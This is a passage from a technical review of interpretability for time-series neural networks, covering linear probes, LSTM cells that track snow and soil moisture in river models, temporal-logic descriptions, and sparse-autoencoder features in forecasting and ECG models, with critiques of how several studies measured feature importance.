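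Squared error depends on the parameter's units, so it is more reliable for comparing layers than for comparing concepts. A later study, *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using correlations. It tested nine foundation models on thirteen kinds of synthetic series. Each score is the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true parameter, divided by the same correlation for a reference estimator that knew the generating rule and all other settings. A score of 1 means that the probe did as well as this estimator. The median was 0.98, but scores for the frequency of a simple oscillation ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. This supports the finding that frequency is hard to recover, although every model scored 0.98 or higher on the driving frequency in another kind of series.

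A probe that easily recovers a parameter may reveal little about the network. The best-fitting slope of a series is a weighted sum of its values, so a linear probe can recover it without any network. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by fitting probes to the raw series, and these recovered trends almost perfectly. For damped oscillations and brief pulses, raw-series probes did no better than chance, while probes on the hidden states did well. The network must therefore have computed something relevant to the oscillations and pulses, whereas an early layer may contain the trend only because it has not yet discarded the input.

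Normalisation also changes what a parameter means. Pandey and colleagues normalise each trend series separately. In a series of 100 steps with noise of standard deviation 1, doubling the slope from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises the normalised slope by only 4 per cent, from 0.0327 to 0.0341, but cuts the normalised noise from 0.33 to 0.17. A unit that seems to respond to the slope may instead be responding to how smooth the line is.

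### Combined concepts

Real series often contain a trend, a cycle and a jump at the same time. Pandey and colleagues combined pairs of concepts in two ways. One method adds the two series. The other starts with the first concept, switches to the second between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through, and switches back between 60 and 80 per cent, with offsets that prevent jumps at the joins. They then applied probes trained on single concepts to the combined series.

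They report that the probes did worse and conclude that the concepts interfere with each other. But they give no figures for the drop, and their more detailed results seem to be evidence against interference. In most layers of Chronos, the vector for a combined series was close to the sum of the vectors for its two parts, with a cosine similarity near 1. The main exception was a level shift combined with sine waves.

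These findings can both be true. Suppose the combined vector is exactly $z_1 + z_2$. A probe trained on the first concept alone then gives

$$W(z_1 + z_2) + b = (Wz_1 + b) + Wz_2$$

The part in brackets is the correct estimate, and $Wz_2$ is an error caused by the second concept. Training did not push the probe toward weights that cancel this error, because the training series never contained the second concept. Yang and colleagues trained their probes on series in which several parameters varied together, and found much less interference. When they added a second, higher tone to a series, the score for the lower tone's frequency fell by at most 0.033 in six of the nine models. A transferred probe may therefore perform poorly only because it needs retraining, while the network still encodes the information.

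Cosine similarity can also make the vectors look more additive than they are. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) add up to (20, 0), but the unrelated vector (10, 3) has a similarity of 0.96 to this sum because all of these vectors have a large first coordinate. Comparing the sum with vectors of unrelated series would show how much of the similarity is specific to the combination.

### Recoverable but unused information

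A probe can recover a parameter that has little effect on the model's forecast. Yang and colleagues tested this with pairs of series that had the same noise and starting values but differed in one parameter. They compared the change in the forecast with the change that the generating rule implies. A response of 1 means the forecast changed as the best possible forecast would, and a negative response means it changed in the wrong direction.

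Across the 63 combinations of model and parameter, the median response was 0.46. Eight of the nine models had near-perfect probe scores for the slope of a linear trend, but in three of them a steeper trend changed the forecast in the wrong direction. TimesFM 3 had a probe score of only 0.37 for the slope, and a more flexible probe did not recover it, but its forecasts responded to the slope almost perfectly, with a response of 1.01. A failed probe therefore does not show that a model does not use a property.

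Yang and colleagues also looked at how changing the parameter moved the hidden state. By squared length, 99.6 per cent of the movement was in directions with no immediate effect on the forecast. A random movement would have about 98 per cent of its squared length in such directions, because the hidden state has 768 coordinates and a forecast of 16 numbers can depend on at most 16 independent directions at any one point.

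Results from synthetic series may not carry over to real ones. When Yang and colleagues added artificial trends to recordings from an electricity transformer, the forecasts responded in the wrong direction at every strength tested. When they added the strongest trends to other recordings, the response was 0.89 on electricity-consumption data and 0.71 on weather data. It is therefore worth adding a known pattern to the kind of recordings the network normally receives, as well as to plain noise.

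### From a layer to a unit

A linear probe uses every unit in a layer, so even a perfect probe doesn't show that any single unit carries the property. Suppose a property $s$ has a variance of 1, and an unrelated disturbance $n$ has a variance of 9. Unit A computes $s + n$ and unit B computes $n$. Their correlations with the property are 0.32 and 0, so neither looks useful. A probe that subtracts B from A recovers the property exactly. Its weights are 1 for A and −1 for B, equal in size, although B contains no information about the property.

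Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal*, found a similar contrast in networks that recognise which movement a person is imagining. They correlated the activations of individual filters with the power in five frequency bands. The correlations averaged near zero, with standard deviations of only 0.16 to 0.27, so most were weak. A regression on all the filters together recovered the power much better, and for one electrode it explained about 80 per cent of the variance in power between 10 and 12 Hz.

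Pooling over time can also lead to a misleading name for a single unit. For example, a unit might be 0 before a level shift and 1 after it. In a series of 100 tokens with a shift after the 70th, its average is 0.3. A probe can recover the time of the shift from this average, so the unit might be named for shift timing even though it only responds to a high level. Plotting its activation map would show this.

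Matched pairs of series give more direct evidence about a single unit. The two series differ in one parameter and have the same noise, so comparing the unit's activation maps shows the effect of that parameter. For the filter −1, 2, −1, adding a constant or a straight trend changes nothing, because the weights cancel both. Making a spike taller or adding an upward level shift raises the output. Matched pairs can also separate properties that occur together in real data, such as the height of a spike and the volatility around it.

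### Memory cells in river models

Synthetic tests cover only patterns that someone thought to generate. Sometimes another instrument or model has recorded a quantity that the network never received as input but might have had to infer. This quantity can replace $s(t)$ in the correlation formula, and so can an event, such as a valve opening, coded as a series of ones and zeros.

The clearest examples come from hydrology, where networks predict a river's flow from the weather. Snow that falls in December may not reach the river until April, so a good prediction depends on how much snow is on the ground. Conventional models calculate this amount with explicit equations. A network receives only weather data, but it may have learned to track the amount of snow too.

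These networks are usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. Each memory cell stores a number, the cell state $c_t$, and updates it once per time step:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

*Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) explains that the forget gate $f_t$ can delete what the cell has stored, and that the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new information, $g_t$, enters the cell. An output gate controls how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives. A cell can therefore act like a bucket that fills with snow and empties as the snow melts. In the example below, the cell adds each day's snowfall and halves its value on the two warm days, while the real snow melts by 2.5 units a day.

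| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (warm) | 5 (warm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Forget gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cell state | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Snow on the ground | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The correlation between the cell state and the snow on the ground is 0.96. The cell's value is higher on day 4, when it did not snow, than on day 1, when it snowed, so a single day's weather does not explain it.

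Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, looked for such cells in two American river basins. In one, 56 per cent of the precipitation fell in freezing temperatures, while the other had no snow. They trained a separate ten-cell LSTM for each basin on about 15 years of daily data. Each network predicted one day's flow from the previous 365 days of precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure.

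Kratzert and colleagues had no measurements of snow or soil water to compare with the cells, so they used a well-established conventional model to calculate the water stored in snow, in the upper soil and in a lower zone that represents groundwater. They correlated each cell state with these quantities over the 365 days of each input sequence, then averaged the correlations over about 13 years of test data.

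Several cells had average correlations above 0.5 with the soil stores, and in the snowy basin some cells also correlated this strongly with the snow. Many of the soil cells correlated with both the upper and the lower store, so the correlations did not establish which one they represented. Kratzert and colleagues could not explain why the correlations with groundwater were higher in the basin where groundwater contributed a smaller share of the flow.

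A cell could correlate with snow only because it rises in winter and falls in spring, and slowly changing series often correlate by chance. Kratzert and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients to examine what drove the cell that correlated best with snow. This method changes the input gradually from all zeros to the real weather and adds up how much each value affects the cell along the way. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, and both mattered only when temperatures were near or below freezing. A cell that merely followed the calendar would not show this pattern, so it is stronger evidence than the correlation that the cell tracks snow.

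### Why this suits recurrent cells

The length of history that influences a recurrent cell varies. Kratzert and colleagues measured how many days of past weather influenced the flow prediction in the snowy basin. The number was below 10 to 20 days in late summer and rose to 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, which reaches back roughly to the first snowfall. In the basin without snow, it ranged from about 10 days in summer to a median of 120 in the wet season.

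Clustering windows would require a single length for all of these cases. A 20-day window in April would leave out most of the snowfall that raised the cell's value, while a 150-day window in August would consist mostly of weather that no longer affected it. Two windows that produce the same cell value may also look different, because one large snowfall can raise the value as much as ten small ones. Correlating the cell's value with the amount of snow on the ground on the same day avoids both problems, because each number already summarises the past.

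It still helps to know how far back a response reaches. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) measured this by cutting the input into pieces and shuffling them. If the pieces are long enough to contain all the history a layer uses, shuffling hardly changes the layer's response. They found the piece length at which the similarity between the shuffled and original responses reached half its maximum. In their network, this length grew exponentially from layer to layer. The same test would work for a single cell.

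The starting point of each sequence can lower a correlation. An LSTM's cells all start at zero, so in a sequence that begins in January, the snow cell starts at zero even if snow already covers the ground. Leaving out the first months of each sequence when computing the correlation would reduce this effect.

### A river with exactly known states

Imperfect reference data limit the correlation. If a conventional model's soil moisture estimate has a correlation of 0.7 with the true soil moisture, a cell that follows the true value perfectly will have a correlation of only 0.7 with the model's estimate.

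In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) avoided this ceiling by simulating the river. They used a conventional model to produce 200 years of weather, snow, soil water and river flow. They then trained an LSTM on the weather and flow, and compared its 28 hidden features with the simulated snow and soil water. These gave an exact reference because the conventional model had computed the flow from them.

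Some features followed the snow and soil water, but Khandelwal and colleagues describe the agreement as "not very high". The best snow feature faded much more gradually than the snow. This may be because a cell that loses half its value each day, as in the example above, never quite reaches zero, while real snow is gone on a particular day.

They also trained separate networks to predict snow and soil water, and gave these predictions to the network that predicted the flow. With training on the first 120 years, this reduced the average error on the last 80 years from 0.72 to 0.50, which suggests that the original LSTM had not fully learned the two quantities. However, the soil-water network also received the soil water at the start of each 180-day sequence, so some of the improvement may come from a longer memory.

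### Probing 669 catchments

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, training one LSTM with 64 cells on 669 British catchments, the areas of land that drain into each river. They argue against looking for a quantity in single cells, because a network can store it across several cells or as the difference between two. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes the network more likely to keep copies in different places.

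They therefore fitted linear probes to all 64 cell states to predict snow depth and soil moisture at four depths, neither of which the network had received. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a dataset that a land-surface model calculates from past weather. Each probe used the same weights for all catchments, so it could succeed only if the network stored the information in the same way for each one.

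Lees and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the probe predicted a catchment's soil moisture from the cell states of a different catchment. In the other, they shifted the inputs by 180 days. The table gives the correlations with soil moisture.

| Depth of soil | 0–7 cm | 7–28 cm | 28–100 cm | 100–289 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct catchment and time | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Different catchment | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
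| Shifted by 180 days | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The main analysis gives slightly lower medians for three of the four depths, including 0.77 for the deepest layer. The high correlations in the second row show that much of the agreement comes from conditions that British catchments share, since most of the country is wet or dry at the same time, so only the difference between the first two rows is evidence about a particular catchment.

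The seasonal signal can also survive the 180-day shift. Shifting a yearly cycle by half a year almost exactly inverts it, and a probe fitted to the shifted data can correct this with a negative weight. The correlation of 0.63 at 28 to 100 cm may therefore come largely from the season. An untrained LSTM would be another useful control, because even an LSTM with random weights can store a running summary of recent rain, and ERA5-Land soil moisture is calculated from the weather.

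A search can easily miss a concept that is rare in the data. When Lees and colleagues fitted a snow probe to all 669 catchments, the penalty on large weights reduced every weight to zero, so the probe found nothing. Only 33 catchments had much snow, and a probe fitted to these alone, for the same network, reached a median correlation of 0.84. Squaring that correlation gives about 71 per cent of the variance explained, not the 84 per cent the paper states. Cell 48, one of the two cells with the largest weights, varied in winter and hardly changed in summer, so a single cell carried some of the signal.

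The correlations do not measure absolute amounts. The soil-moisture probes tracked the rises and falls within each catchment but not the differences in average wetness between catchments. Adding a separate constant for each catchment largely corrected this, as did replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

The choice of reference also affects the result. The median correlation with satellite estimates of soil moisture was lower, at 0.64. But the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so the lower figure may reflect the reference data as much as the network.

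### Temporal-logic formulas

Slope, power and snow depth are single quantities, but many patterns are sequences, such as a rise followed by a long plateau. Signal temporal logic can describe these in a form that a program can check. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, give the example of a room that reaches 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stays above 22 degrees for an hour. If $x$ is the temperature, the formula is

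$$\mathbf F_{[0,10]}\big(x \ge 25 \;\wedge\; \mathbf G_{[0,60]}\, x \ge 22\big)$$

$\mathbf F$ means "at some point in this interval", $\mathbf G$ means "throughout this interval", and $\wedge$ means "and". The language also has "not" and "until" for building more complex descriptions.

Each formula has a robustness score at every time step, which measures the margin by which the series satisfies it. A negative score means the series does not satisfy the formula. For $x \ge 25$, the score is $x - 25$. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, $\mathbf G$ takes the lowest score in its interval, and $\mathbf F$ takes the highest. If the room reaches 27 degrees after 8 minutes and dips to 23 half an hour later, the two parts score 2 and 1, so the whole formula scores 1.

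Ferfoglia and colleagues use these formulas to build a classifier that is interpretable by design. It compares each series with a set of formulas and bases its prediction on how well the series matches them. They do not use the formulas to name hidden units in an already trained network.

The formulas could serve that purpose too. Because the robustness score is a number at each time step, it can replace $s(t)$ in the correlation formula. The steps with a score of zero or more also form a mask, which requires no human annotator. One could compute the mask's IoU with a unit's most active steps, as Network Dissection does.

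The filter −1, 2, −1, which responds equally to the spike 0, 3, 0 and the jump 0, 6, 6, shows how this would work. The formula

$$x \ge 2 \;\wedge\; \mathbf F_{[1,1]}\, x \le 1$$

describes a high value followed immediately by a low one. At the middle step, the spike scores 1 and the jump scores −5. The formula therefore covers only half of what excites the unit, and a full description would have to join it with a second formula for jumps.

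To choose which formulas to test, Ferfoglia and colleagues generate them at random, limit their length, and keep those whose scores differ enough from those of the formulas they already have. When two formulas behave alike, they prefer the simpler one. This search could find patterns nobody had thought of, but a formula with oddly specific thresholds may match a unit well and still mean nothing to an engineer or a doctor.

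## Replacing single units with sparse learned features

The filter −1, 2, −1 gives the same value for a spike and a jump, so its output alone cannot distinguish them. Other units in the same layer may respond differently to the two patterns, allowing the layer as a whole to distinguish them. Several studies from 2026 therefore interpret combinations of units found with a sparse autoencoder.

### Why units mix patterns

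Suppose a layer contains the spike filter and a second filter, −1, 0, 1, which responds to rises. Three short windows give these values:

| Window | Pattern | Unit A (−1, 2, −1) | Unit B (−1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0 | Spike | 6 | 0 |
| 0, 6, 6 | Jump | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 3, 6 | Steady rise | 0 | 6 |

Both units are mixed, because unit A responds to spikes and jumps, and unit B to jumps and rises. But the two values together identify the pattern, so the layer represents three patterns with two units. Each pattern has its own direction in the plane: (1, 0) for the spike, (0.71, 0.71) for the jump and (0, 1) for the rise.

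Patterns are in superposition when a layer represents more patterns than it has units. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) gives this as the reason single units in a heart-trace model respond to several unrelated things. A layer of 768 units can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many thousands that are nearly at right angles. When patterns use these nearly perpendicular directions, each one slightly disturbs the readings of the others. The disturbance stays small as long as few patterns occur at once, so a network can gain more from the extra patterns than it loses in precision.

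### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains on the activations of a finished network. It has many more features than the layer has units, but may use only a few of them at a time. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, used the TopK version:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc},\; k\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

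Here $x$ is the vector of a layer's activations at one token. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ computes a score for every feature. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, by its score and adds the results. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. This requires activations from many series, but no labels.

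In the small example, suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above, with $k = 1$ and no constants. The jump's activations (6, 6) give scores of 6 for the spike feature, 8.5 for the jump feature and 6 for the rise feature. TopK keeps only the jump feature, and multiplying its direction by 8.5 gives back (6, 6). The spike's activations (6, 0) give scores of 6, 4.2 and 0, so TopK keeps only the spike feature. Each pattern now has its own feature, whereas each unit responded to more than one pattern.

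The preference for few features is an assumption about how to describe the data. The jump 0, 6, 6 is also the sum of the spike 0, 3, 0 and the rise 0, 3, 6. A dictionary that includes a jump feature needs only that feature to describe it, while a smaller dictionary without one needs two. Both descriptions fit the series perfectly, so the features someone finds depend partly on the size of the dictionary and on $k$.

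Often, some features never reach the top $k$. These dead features take up space in the dictionary but describe nothing, so most training procedures include a step to revive them. The remaining features have no names, so someone still has to study each one as they would a unit, by collecting the windows that activate it or comparing it with known quantities.

### Are features easier to name than units?

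Duan and colleagues tested this on a transformer pretrained on 12-lead electrocardiograms. The model splits each lead into 100-millisecond patches, which gives 1,200 tokens per recording, and represents each token with 768 units. Their autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which 128 were active per token on average, and was trained on about nine million tokens.

In the last layer, the best single feature for each of 16 diagnoses separated recordings with the diagnosis from those without it better, on average, than the best single unit did. The best features had a mean AUROC of 0.88, and the best units 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a random recording with the diagnosis ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For abnormal waveform measurements, such as an unusually wide main wave, the averages were 0.90 for features and 0.83 for units.

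Some features were active in specific places. One responded to a single premature heartbeat and the pause after it, but not to the normal beats around it. Another, which identified slow heart rhythms, was active on the long flat stretches between beats. A flat stretch of 100 milliseconds looks much the same at any heart rate, so this feature must depend on information that attention brought in from other tokens.

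The comparison somewhat favours the features, because it sets the best of 8,192 features against the best of 768 units. Even 8,192 random directions might include some that separate a diagnosis better than any unit. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026), a benchmark of six heart-trace models, adds random directions as a control. Linear probes on the features averaged 0.946 for the diagnoses, against 0.929 for probes on the units, but the feature probes used each feature's maximum over the recording, while the unit probes used averages. The gain may come partly from this difference in pooling, because one abnormal beat can determine a maximum and hardly change an average.

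Some networks may have little superposition to undo. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained a PatchTST forecaster with one transformer layer on eight standard benchmarks and found that it forecast about as well as the published three-layer version on most of them. The studied part of the layer had between 32 and 256 units. Yıldırım replaced its activations with reconstructions from autoencoders that had 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as units.

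Forecast error differed by an average of only 0.214 per cent between the largest and smallest dictionaries. If the layer contained many overlapping patterns, the largest should have preserved the forecasts much better. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold moved the forecasts by about 0.03 standard deviations. Yıldırım concludes that good forecasts on these benchmarks do not require superposition, since a layer with fewer patterns than units can represent them without sharing units.

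The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, and except on the traffic data, at most 7 per cent of their features were dead. They therefore captured additional structure, but this structure made little difference to the forecasts. In a small forecaster like this one, it makes sense to study the units directly before training an autoencoder.

### What the features of Chronos respond to

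Mishra studied a much larger model, Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters. Its 24 encoder blocks process the known part of a series, and its 24 decoder blocks produce the forecast. Mishra knew of only one earlier analysis of the internal workings of a time-series transformer, in which Kalnāre and colleagues studied a small classifier.

Mishra trained a separate autoencoder at each of six points in the model. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, eight times the number of units, and kept 64 active per token. To label the features, Mishra correlated their activity with the known properties of synthetic series. A feature received one of ten labels if its highest correlation passed a threshold, and otherwise remained unknown. Of the 49,152 features, 8,462 (17.2 per cent) received a label.

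| Point in the model | Features labelled | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 5 | 4.9% | High frequency (97), high volatility (68) |
| Encoder block 11 | 25.8% | Upward level shift (1,024), noise (413) |
| Encoder block 23 | 59.8% | Seasonality (1,439), upward level shift (1,097) |
| Decoder block 11 | 3.1% | Low frequency (83), seasonality and low volatility (33 each) |
| Cross-attention in decoder block 11 | 4.2% | Seasonality (91), low frequency (82) |
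| Decoder block 23 | 5.5% | Low volatility (94), low frequency (93) |

Mishra interprets this as a hierarchy in which early blocks represent simple local properties, the middle of the encoder detects changes, and the last encoder block contains a full description of the series for the decoder to use.

The percentages may reflect the autoencoders more than the model. Mishra also reports that 4.8 per cent of features were active at all in block 5, 23.3 per cent in block 11 and 54.0 per cent in block 23. These figures almost match the percentages of features that were labelled. A dead feature cannot correlate with anything, so block 5 may have few labels because more than 95 per cent of its features were dead. A better-trained autoencoder might find many more patterns there.

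The label "upward level shift" also needs checking. Block 11 has 1,024 features with this label and fewer than ten for downward shifts, which is odd for a block that supposedly detects changes. As with single units, some of these features may respond to any high value instead of the change itself. Plotting their activity on series that are high throughout would show which ones do.

### Does every feature matter?

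Mishra then tested whether the model uses the features. The test sets one feature to zero, decodes the remaining ones, puts the result back into the model and measures the change in CRPS, a score that compares a range of possible forecasts with the actual values. Lower scores are better. For feature $j$, the change is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CRPS}_j = \mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{original}}$$

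The test data were the ETT benchmark, which contains recordings from electricity transformers. There were 392 ablations in the encoder, and every one of them made the forecasts worse:

| Encoder block | Features tested | Mean change | Median | Largest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
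| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

Mishra concludes that each tested feature contains information that the model uses and cannot recover from the other features. This does not follow if, as the definition reads, the original score comes from the model without the autoencoder. Each test then makes two changes at once, because it replaces the activations $x$ with an imperfect reconstruction $\hat x$ and also removes a feature from it. Writing $\hat x_{-j}$ for the reconstruction without feature $j$, the reported change is

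$$\Delta\mathrm{CRPS}_j = \underbrace{\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat x) - \mathrm{CRPS}(x)}_{\text{cost of the reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat x_{-j}) - \mathrm{CRPS}(\hat x)}_{\text{effect of removing feature } j}$$

Reconstruction worsens the score by the same amount for every feature in a block. If that amount is 2.37, a feature whose removal improves the score by 0.03 still shows a worsening of 2.34 and is counted as important to the model's performance.

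The larger run at block 23 looks very much like this. Features that represent different things should matter to different degrees, but 200 ablations gave almost the same change, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A shared change of about 2.37 from reconstruction error would explain both the size of the changes and their similarity.

Mishra also removed features cumulatively and recorded the score after 1, 2, 4 and more removals. In the larger run, the score went from 3.59 to 3.58 after 200 removals. If each of these features were necessary, removing all of them should have done far more damage than removing one.

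The cumulative curves also start at different values, 7.05 for block 5, 2.61 for block 11 and 3.62 for block 23. An untouched model would have the same score on the same test windows regardless of the block being studied, so these starting values must already include the effect of an autoencoder, a removed feature or both.

In the smaller run, removing 64 features at block 23 improved the score from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that the block contains features for other kinds of data that reduce performance on this benchmark. The larger run did not reproduce the improvement, so it may have been an artifact of the smaller run.

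Differences between features in the same block are more informative because the effect of reconstruction error cancels out. In block 11, removing feature 4616 raised the score by 38.61, while the median increase was 1.26. Removing the first 64 features in that block raised the score from 2.61 to 25.32. These results support the claim that the model depends heavily on a few features in the middle of the encoder, but not that it depends on all of them.

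Even this needs repeating with more data. The smaller runs used 256 windows and four sampled forecasts per window. The larger run used four times as many windows and twice as many forecasts per window, which should reduce random variation by a factor of about three. But the standard deviation at block 23 fell by a factor of about 70, so something else must have differed between the runs. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* also gives reason for caution. It reports redundant components in the middle layers of leading models and finds that the models tolerate ablations well.

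The simplest remedy is to use the score with the complete reconstruction in place as the baseline. This baseline matters in other models too. *TimeSAE*, a study of the foundation model MOMENT, reports features that steer forecasts in predictable ways, but its reconstructions explain 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, so about a fifth is missing before anyone changes a feature. *TimeSAE* is also the name of an unrelated method by Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), which learns features from a model's inputs and predictions without using its hidden activations. Those features may explain the model's predictions, but they do not explain its units.

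Duan and colleagues did compare ablations with the full reconstruction, but their result was nearly certain in advance. They trained a linear predictor on the heart-trace model's last layer and calculated which feature contributed most to the predictor's output. Setting that feature to zero lowered the output for one heart condition by 0.62, while removing a random feature or one for a different condition changed nothing. Removing a feature from a linear predictor changes the output by exactly that feature's contribution, and they had chosen the first feature because its contribution was large and one of the controls because it contributed nothing.

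### Features designed for forecasting models

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token separately, without information about which variable the token belongs to or what came just before it. *TSAE* changes the design in three ways to use this information.

The first change concerns variables. Each token uses a dictionary that all variables share and a smaller one that belongs to its own variable $c$:

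$$\hat h = D^{sh} z^{sh} + D^{priv}_c z^{priv} + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, each $D$ holds the directions of one dictionary, and each $z$ holds the feature values. A shared feature can represent a daily rise that occurs in several measurements, while a private one can represent a pattern found only in the oil temperature. The method encourages this division but cannot guarantee it.

Gating addresses a side effect of the usual sparsity penalty. Many autoencoders keep few features active by adding $\lambda z$ to the training error. For a single feature with the true value $a$, minimising $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a response of 6 becomes 5 and a response of 1 becomes 0, so the feature no longer measures the strength of the pattern correctly. *TSAE* computes two numbers instead. A gate $g$ decides whether the feature is active, and a separate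 magnitude $m$ gives its value:

$$z = \mathbf 1[g(h) > 0] \odot m(h)$$

The penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not shrink the magnitude directly.

The continuity penalty discourages features from switching on and off between similar neighbouring patches:

$$L_{temp} = \mathbb E\big[\,w_p\,\lVert z_{p+1} - z_p \rVert_1\big], \qquad w_p = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(\bar x_{p+1}, \bar x_p)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

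where $\bar x_p$ is the normalised stretch of the series in patch $p$. With $\sigma = 1$, identical patches have a weight of 1, and patches at a distance of 2 have a weight of 0.14. Features can therefore still change quickly when the series does.

*TSAE* compares this design with four simpler autoencoders on a frozen PatchTST forecaster. The table shows how much the forecasts changed (multiplied by 1,000) when the reconstruction replaced the hidden state, and how strongly the features correlated with physical properties of the signal, such as slope and volatility. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

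| Dataset | Forecast change, *TSAE* | Forecast change, best other | Physical correlation, *TSAE* | Physical correlation, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| ETTh2 | 2.70 | 3.66 | 0.571 | 0.752 |
| ETTm1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0.571 | 0.598 |
| Weather | 2.52 | 2.84 | 0.310 | 0.321 |

The new design preserved the forecasts best on all four datasets, but never had the best physical correlation. On ETTh2, the autoencoder that disturbed the forecasts most had the highest correlation, 0.752. Many of the differences in correlation are small compared with the variation between runs, so the new design may not be worse on this measure. But there is no sign that a more faithful reconstruction makes features easier to match with measurable properties.

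*TSAE*'s advantage in preserving forecasts also has less interesting explanations. Only *TSAE* had a final training stage that directly rewarded preserving the forecasts. Its private dictionaries also add capacity. Every method has 2,048 features available for each token, but with seven variables the *TSAE* dictionaries contain 1,792 + 7 × 256 = 3,584 features in total.

On DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, the new design ranked third of five at both reconstructing the hidden state and preserving the forecasts. An ordinary gated autoencoder ranked first, but it had 314 active features per token against 215, and having more active features makes reconstruction easier. On iTransformer, another transformer, *TSAE* was again the best.

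Features switched on and off less often than in the other methods, but the continuity penalty contributed little to this. Removing the penalty raised the switching rate on ETTh1 only from 0.086 to 0.091, while removing the private dictionaries raised it to 0.145.

The code is also not very sparse. Between 205 and 251 features were active per token on the four datasets, compared with 64 in Chronos. Explaining a single patch completely would require understanding more than 200 features.

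### The TSEVAL checks

*TSAE* comes with six checks, called TSEVAL. Three test whether the reconstruction preserves the hidden state, whether each feature is active in a coherent set of variables and times, and whether its strength follows a measurable property of the signal. The others test whether the forecast depends on the feature, whether subtracting its direction from the original hidden state has the same effect, and whether features add anything to ordinary maps of important inputs. A feature that passes one check may fail another, so a claim about a feature should cover only what the passed checks support.

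The test of forecast dependence avoids the problem in the Chronos study. With $f$ for the rest of the forecaster, $y$ for the actual values and $\ell$ for the forecast error, it measures

$$\mathrm{FIS}_i = \mathbb E\big[\ell(f(\hat h^{(-i)}), y) - \ell(f(\hat h), y)\big]$$

Both forecasts pass through the autoencoder, so its reconstruction cost cancels and the difference comes from removing feature $i$.

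A case study used the same baseline for a few selected features, but measured how far the forecast moved instead of how much worse it became. Two shared features correlated with the signal's steepness, at 0.74 and 0.72. Each selected feature had a control that was active about equally often but matched the physical property less well. Removing the selected shared features moved the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as far as removing their controls. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1 but only 1.30 on ETTm1 and 1.06 on ETTh2.

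Two features can be active equally often but have very different values when active. Removing the one with larger values changes the hidden state more, which could change the forecast more regardless of what the feature represents. Using control features whose removal changes the hidden state by the same amount would rule this out.

### Time windows and variables in hospital records

Intensive-care records are harder to describe than sensor data. They contain more than a hundred kinds of measurements and treatments, recorded at irregular times, and a medical problem may involve several of them over many hours. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore build both time and variables into each feature of their method, TI-SAE.

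It works on the first stage of a trained network's output, which they arrange in a grid of times and variables. For time $t$ and variable $v$, leaving out a constant, the reconstruction is

$$\hat H(t,v) = \sum_k A_k(t)\,M_k(t)\,W_{k,v}\,p_k$$

$A_k(t)$ is the activity of feature $k$, $W_{k,v}$ is its weight for each variable, and $p_k$ is its direction in the hidden state. Only three variables per feature have weights above zero in this step. $M_k(t)$ limits the feature to at most four stretches of time, each with the shape of a bell curve:

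$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

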